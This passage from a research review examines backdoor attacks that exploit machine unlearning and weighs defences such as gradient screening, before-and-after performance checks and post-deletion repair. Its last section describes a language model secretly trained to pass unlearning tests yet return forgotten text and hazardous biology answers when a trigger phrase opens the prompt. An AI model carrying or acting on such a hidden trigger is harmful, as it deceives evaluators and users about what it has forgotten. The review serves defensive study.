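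They designed the method for a different attack, in which the user asks the builder to replace training images with subtly altered versions, claiming, for example, that the originals contain noise. The attacker chooses the alterations to push the model towards a particular mistake, so it makes sense to look for unusual gradients. They say the attack also extends to deleting whole images, but a dormant backdoor leaves fewer signs for the method to detect. Zhao and colleagues' camouflage images have correct labels and the model has trained on them for 250 passes, so it probably predicts them well, and well-predicted examples usually have small gradients. The attack makes those gradients oppose the effect of the trigger, but a builder who doesn't know the trigger can't check for this.

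*FedMUA* (2025) applies a simpler rule in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates instead of their data. Li and colleagues list a version of the dormant backdoor attack for this setting. The defender adds up the sizes of the gradients that each client sends in a training round and treats totals above the upper quartile as malicious. In the paper's MNIST example, the two malicious clients generally sent larger updates in the early rounds.

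But about a quarter of any set of values lies above its upper quartile, so the rule flags about that share even when there is no attack. An attacker who spreads a deletion over many small requests, as in BAU, may also stay below the limit.

### Screening requests by the model's performance

The builder can instead compare the model before and after a deletion, but the change in overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an attack took place. In Zhao and colleagues' first-order experiment, the attack lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but deleting the same number of random images from a clean model lowered it by 7.4 points. With SISA, the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points while activating the backdoor almost completely.

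Checking the images in the deletion request is more promising. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes BAU's proposed defence as comparing the model's performance on clean data and on the suppressing images, and possibly refusing the request if the difference is too large. This could work because the suppressing images contain the trigger, so a model retrained without them may start to assign many of them to the attacker's class. After an honest deletion, the model should still classify most of the deleted images correctly and make more varied mistakes on the rest. The builder could train a trial model without the requested images, run them through it and look for a sudden shift towards one class.

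The BAU paper reports that its two detection methods, which use only the model's output probabilities, are effective but work less well when the builder uses shards. Shards make the attack take more effort, so the builder would have to weigh that benefit against weaker detection. An attacker could also hide the change by requesting deletion of the images in small batches, if the builder compares each model only with the previous one. Comparing each model with the original would avoid this.

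The same check would probably fail against UNCLEAN, whose deletion request contains clean images without the trigger. After Fisher forgetting on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy on the deleted images was 0% with or without the attack. Its accuracy on the retained images was 70.2% with the attack and 71.5% without it.

Arazzi and colleagues are probably right that screening requests can't reliably stop this kind of attack. Even with a perfect detector, the builder would still have to delete data that the attacker really did supply. But their claim covers all defences, and the evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. After the deletion, the model contains an active backdoor, and the builder can use any method that works on ordinary backdoors. Liu and colleagues make a similar point in their survey, that defences applied during or after unlearning are much less specific to one kind of attack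 than checks on the request.

There is little evidence on whether such repairs work. Pruning failed in Zhao and colleagues' test. Fine-tuning on trusted clean data often weakens ordinary backdoors without removing them completely, but it remains untested against backdoors activated by deletion. The builder would also have to repeat the repair after each deletion, or process deletions in batches so that fewer repairs are needed. All the deletion-activated attacks described here targeted image classifiers, so it is uncertain how they would work on language models.

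### When the party doing the unlearning is the attacker

None of these protections helps if the model's developer is malicious. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who makes a language model unlearn something, releases it publicly and presents it as safe. The developer secretly trains the model to give the forgotten answers when a prompt begins with a particular phrase.

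In one experiment, the model had to forget the text of the Harry Potter books. The table gives its scores for reproducing the text word for word and for answering questions about it. Lower scores mean the model forgot more.

| Model | Word-for-word text | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.70 | 45.83 |
| Honest unlearning with NPO | 0.00 | 23.93 |
| Malicious unlearning, without the trigger | 0.02 | 24.42 |
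| Malicious unlearning, with the trigger | 90.71 | 55.52 |

Without the trigger, the backdoored model behaves just like one unlearned without a backdoor, so it would pass standard tests of forgetting. The trigger had a weaker effect in some other settings. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, it raised accuracy from 31.6% to 58.1% in a model unlearned by scrambling its internal representations, but only from 29.1% to 38.7% in one unlearned with NPO.

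Shang and colleagues found that the trigger works largely because language models attend strongly to the first few tokens of a prompt. When they blocked attention to those tokens, the word-for-word score with the trigger fell from 90.71 to 0.14, but the question score fell only to 40.77. Without the trigger, the question score rose from 24.42 to 32.85, so the model had also become slightly worse at forgetting.

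They recommend that anyone who releases an unlearned model should test whether various triggers bring back the forgotten material, and publish the results. A user who downloads the model can also run these tests, but has to guess the trigger phrase. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning on clean data, which might weaken the hidden link but could also bring back the forgotten material without any trigger.
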